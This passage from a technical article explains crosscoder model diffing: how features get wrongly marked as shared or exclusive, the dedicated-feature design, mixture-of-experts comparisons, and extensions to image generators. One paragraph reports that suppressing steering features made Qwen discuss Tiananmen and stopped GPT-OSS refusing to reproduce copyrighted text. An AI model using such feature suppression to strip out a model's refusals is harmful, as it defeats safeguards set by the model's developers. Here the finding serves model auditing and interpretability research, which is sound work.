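|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | (3, 4) | (0, 5, 0) | 5 / (5 + 5) = 0.5 |
| Door | 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 / (2 + 0) = 1 |
| Window | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 4) | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 |

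The reconstruction is 1·(3, 4) + 2·(0, 2) = (3, 8) for A and (0, 5, 0) for B. The penalty on the active features is λ[1·(5 + 5) + 2·(2 + 0)] = 14λ. The tree feature is shared, and the door feature is exclusive to A. The window feature is weighted towards B, and researchers use different cut-offs for calling such a feature exclusive.

Lindsey's team trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model and the rest mostly shared. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret, and the team described the results as very preliminary.

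### Features wrongly marked as exclusive

Many features that look exclusive to one model under this method are in fact shared. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the error to the penalty on the lengths of the directions. They compared Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with its chat version and identified two ways a feature of both models can appear to belong only to the chat model.

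Complete shrinkage occurs when the sparsity penalty outweighs the improvement in reconstruction for the model that uses the feature less. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, λ is 1, and f is fixed at 1. A direction of length d gives a loss of (1 − d)² + d in the chat model, which is lowest at d = 0.5. In the base model the loss is (0.4 − d)² + d, which is lowest at d = 0. The crosscoder learns no direction for the base model, so the relative norm wrongly indicates that the concept is exclusive to the chat model.

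Latent decoupling arises because the sparsity penalty is the same for two descriptions of a shared concept. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a length of 1 and active on the same inputs, also have a total penalty of 2. Training can end with either description, so a shared concept can appear as two exclusive features. Minder's team found pairs of exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction in the two models.

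To detect both errors, the researchers take a supposedly exclusive feature and find the multiple β of its chat direction that best fits each model's activations. In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has length 0.5, so the best β is 2 for the chat model and 0.8 for the base model. The ratio of 0.8 to 2, or 0.4, shows that the base model holds the concept, since a truly exclusive feature would have a ratio near 0. Repeating the fit on the base model's reconstruction and on its leftover error distinguishes decoupling, which leaves the concept in the reconstruction, from shrinkage, which leaves it in the error.

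The original crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them had one of these problems. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not penalize length, so it does not shrink weak directions to zero. It also discourages duplicate features, because they take up two of the limited places when one would be enough. The errors almost disappeared, and the remaining exclusive features included some for false information, personal questions to the chatbot and several kinds of refusal.

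### Features wrongly marked as shared

Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, attributes this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 10 and adds a penalty of 4 in each model that uses it. An exclusive feature then has a net benefit of 6, and a shared one 12. If the dictionary has too few places, shared features fill most of them. An exclusive feature has to cover more inputs to be included, so it tends to mix several unrelated things. In comparisons of language models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

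The team reproduced the effect with artificial data in which the true features were known. With 4,096 dictionary slots for 450 true features, shared and exclusive features were active about equally often. With 1,024 slots for 700 true features, the exclusive ones were active more often. To fix this, the team set aside a small group of features that must have the same direction in both models and are given a much lower sparsity penalty. These capture much of what the models have in common and leave the other features freer to specialise.

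*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has a dictionary of 131,072 features, divided in advance so that 5% can reconstruct only model A's activations, 5% only model B's, and 90% both. An exclusive feature has no direction in the other model, so it isn't trained to fit that model.

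Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, but it also marked more shared concepts as exclusive. They accept this for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm that someone can check.

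Real models come with no list of true concepts, so the researchers tested exclusivity by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations. They trained a linear map between the two models, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to translate each feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, and a language model rated how similar the changes in the two models' answers were. If the changes differed, the feature was probably exclusive. Features from the dedicated blocks mostly got the highest exclusivity score, while many of the standard crosscoder's candidates got the lowest.

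The first comparison was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party line. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it discussed the massacre when the researchers suppressed this feature. Llama had an exclusive feature for claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, the researchers found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, though the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the original.

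Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so finding the useful ones required automatic filtering and steering tests. Which features appeared also varied between training runs. The researchers trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder five times, three times with dedicated blocks of different sizes and twice with new random seeds. The party-line feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, in only two or three. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the method as a way to screen for differences that people should then check, and notes that Anthropic has not yet applied it to frontier models.

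A feature can be exclusive to one model even when both models have the knowledge it represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama also has information about the Communist Party's positions, but it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Similarly, if only one of two image generators had a door feature, the other might still be able to draw doors.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

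*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) comes closer to a controlled change of architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each word fragment through only a few of several small sub-networks, whereas a dense model sends every fragment through all its weights. The researchers trained a small model of each kind on the same billion fragments of scientific papers, code and stories. Both models had five layers and the same number of active weights.

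A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their directions in the two models were almost at right angles. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overstates what the models have in common. This evidence is weak because independently trained networks have no common coordinates, so even a concept that both models encode in the same way will normally have unrelated directions. Comparing directions makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, because the fine-tuned version starts from the original model's weights.

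They then combined BatchTopK with a group of features that must have the same direction in both models. This gave 18,940 shared features (82%), 3,226 exclusive to the dense model (14%) and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model (4%). Unlike in fine-tuned models, the relative norms did not fall into three clear groups, so these numbers depend on where the researchers set the cut-offs. Forcing two unrelated networks to use the same directions may also have made some shared concepts look exclusive.

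The researchers conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer but more specialised features. However, its exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones, and in the earlier crosscoder studies frequent activity was a sign of features that mix several things. The researchers recommend examining what the features respond to as the next step, which would help settle whether they are specialised. The study also used only one trained model of each kind, so it has no seed baseline for the difference between 910 and 3,226.

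### What a crosscoder for image generators would need

These crosscoders all compare language models. The basic method can also be applied to images, because each position on a feature map has one list of channel values, in both U-Nets and transformers. Researchers also train ordinary sparse autoencoders on diffusion models, but training a separate dictionary for each model does not show which features correspond. Training a joint dictionary requires both networks to process the same content at matching positions.

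Language models often split text differently, so one may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken matched the longer pieces and used the activations at the last fragment of each, which worked for about 99% of their texts. For images, a researcher can resample the feature maps to a common grid, as Dravid's team did. The finer grid is safer. In a picture 256 pixels wide, a wave that repeats every 8 pixels has 32 cycles, but a grid 32 points wide can represent at most 16, so resampling to that grid would either delete the wave or turn it into a false one. Bilinear interpolation also adds false waves, as the earlier upsampling example showed.

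As with CKA, diffusion models can take the same inputs directly, while GANs need inversion. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs of activations. With a 32×32 grid, each image gives 1,024 pairs, so about 98,000 images would give the same number. A larger set would be better because neighbouring positions resemble each other. Inverting 98,000 photographs in both StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 would take about a day at the speeds Alaluf's team measured, and inversion errors could make a feature look exclusive to one generator.

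Very large activations cause another difficulty. Some of Qwen's activation vectors had norms up to ten times the median, so Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded any vector with a norm more than twice the median. That rule would not help with diffusion transformers, where a few channels are huge at every position. The constant b can absorb a large value that never changes, but the large value in Stable Diffusion 3 rises during denoising, so a dictionary trained on many denoising steps at once might use some of its features just to track the step. Training on one noise level at a time, or giving each level its own constant, would avoid this.

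The researcher chooses the number of exclusive features in a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder in advance, so that number would not measure how different two generators are. If 5% of the features were reserved for each network, even two identical networks would get 5% each. A better measure is how many of these features pass the steering test, compared with how many pass when the two networks are separate training runs of the same architecture.

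### Features that occupy a circle

Both the autoencoder and the crosscoder assume that a concept has a fixed direction and a varying strength. A phase code doesn't fit this assumption, because its strength stays constant while its direction rotates.

The circle and one-hot layers from the CKA example both encode four positions around a ring. A crosscoder with four features, one for each position, reconstructs both layers perfectly. Each feature has a direction of length 1 in both layers, so every relative norm is 0.5. The crosscoder would mark all four features as shared and would not show that one network uses a phase code and the other a magnitude code.

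The difference is still visible in the directions, since those for opposite positions have a cosine similarity of −1 in the circle layer and 0 in the other layer. A researcher would therefore have to compare how the features are arranged within each network, as well as the lengths of their directions. The cosines can be compared even though the networks' coordinates are unrelated, because each cosine is between two directions from the same network.

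Real positions vary continuously, so a dictionary can only cover a circle with a series of separate directions. The table shows how much of the signal's squared strength is lost, on average, if the directions are evenly spaced and only the nearest one is active:

| Directions around the circle | Largest error in angle | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45° | 18% |
| 8 | 22.5° | 5% |
| 16 | 11.25° | 1.3% |
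| 36 | 5° | 0.25% |

Four directions are enough to reconstruct any angle exactly if two features are active at once. A phase of 30°, for example, is 0.87 along one direction and 0.5 along another. But these strengths add up to 1.37, compared with 1 for a single feature at the right angle, so the penalty on total strength favours many narrow features over a few broad ones. Someone looking through the dictionary would find perhaps 16 features with the same stripes at different offsets, and another such set for each wavelength and orientation. They could easily miss that each set represents a single signal.

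Researchers could search an ordinary dictionary after training for sets of features that together encode a phase. They would group the features whose directions lie close to a common plane, project the layer's activations onto that plane, and plot them. A phase code would appear as a ring, with points at all angles and the same distance from the centre, while magnitude features would appear as points scattered along separate rays from the centre.

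Alternatively, the dictionary could have circles built in, with two directions u_i and v_i for each feature, and an angle θ_i as well as a strength:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i (cos θ_i · u_i + sin θ_i · v_i)

A crosscoder of this kind would give each feature one strength and one angle, shared by both networks, and a separate pair of directions in each network. A whole wave would then be a single feature. The relative norm would still not be conclusive, because a magnitude code for position can partly fit a circle. In the example of generators A and B, a straight line follows half a cosine wave quite closely. But the pair of directions would make the cheek experiment described earlier for StyleGAN3 easier to run, because a researcher could change the angle without changing the strength.
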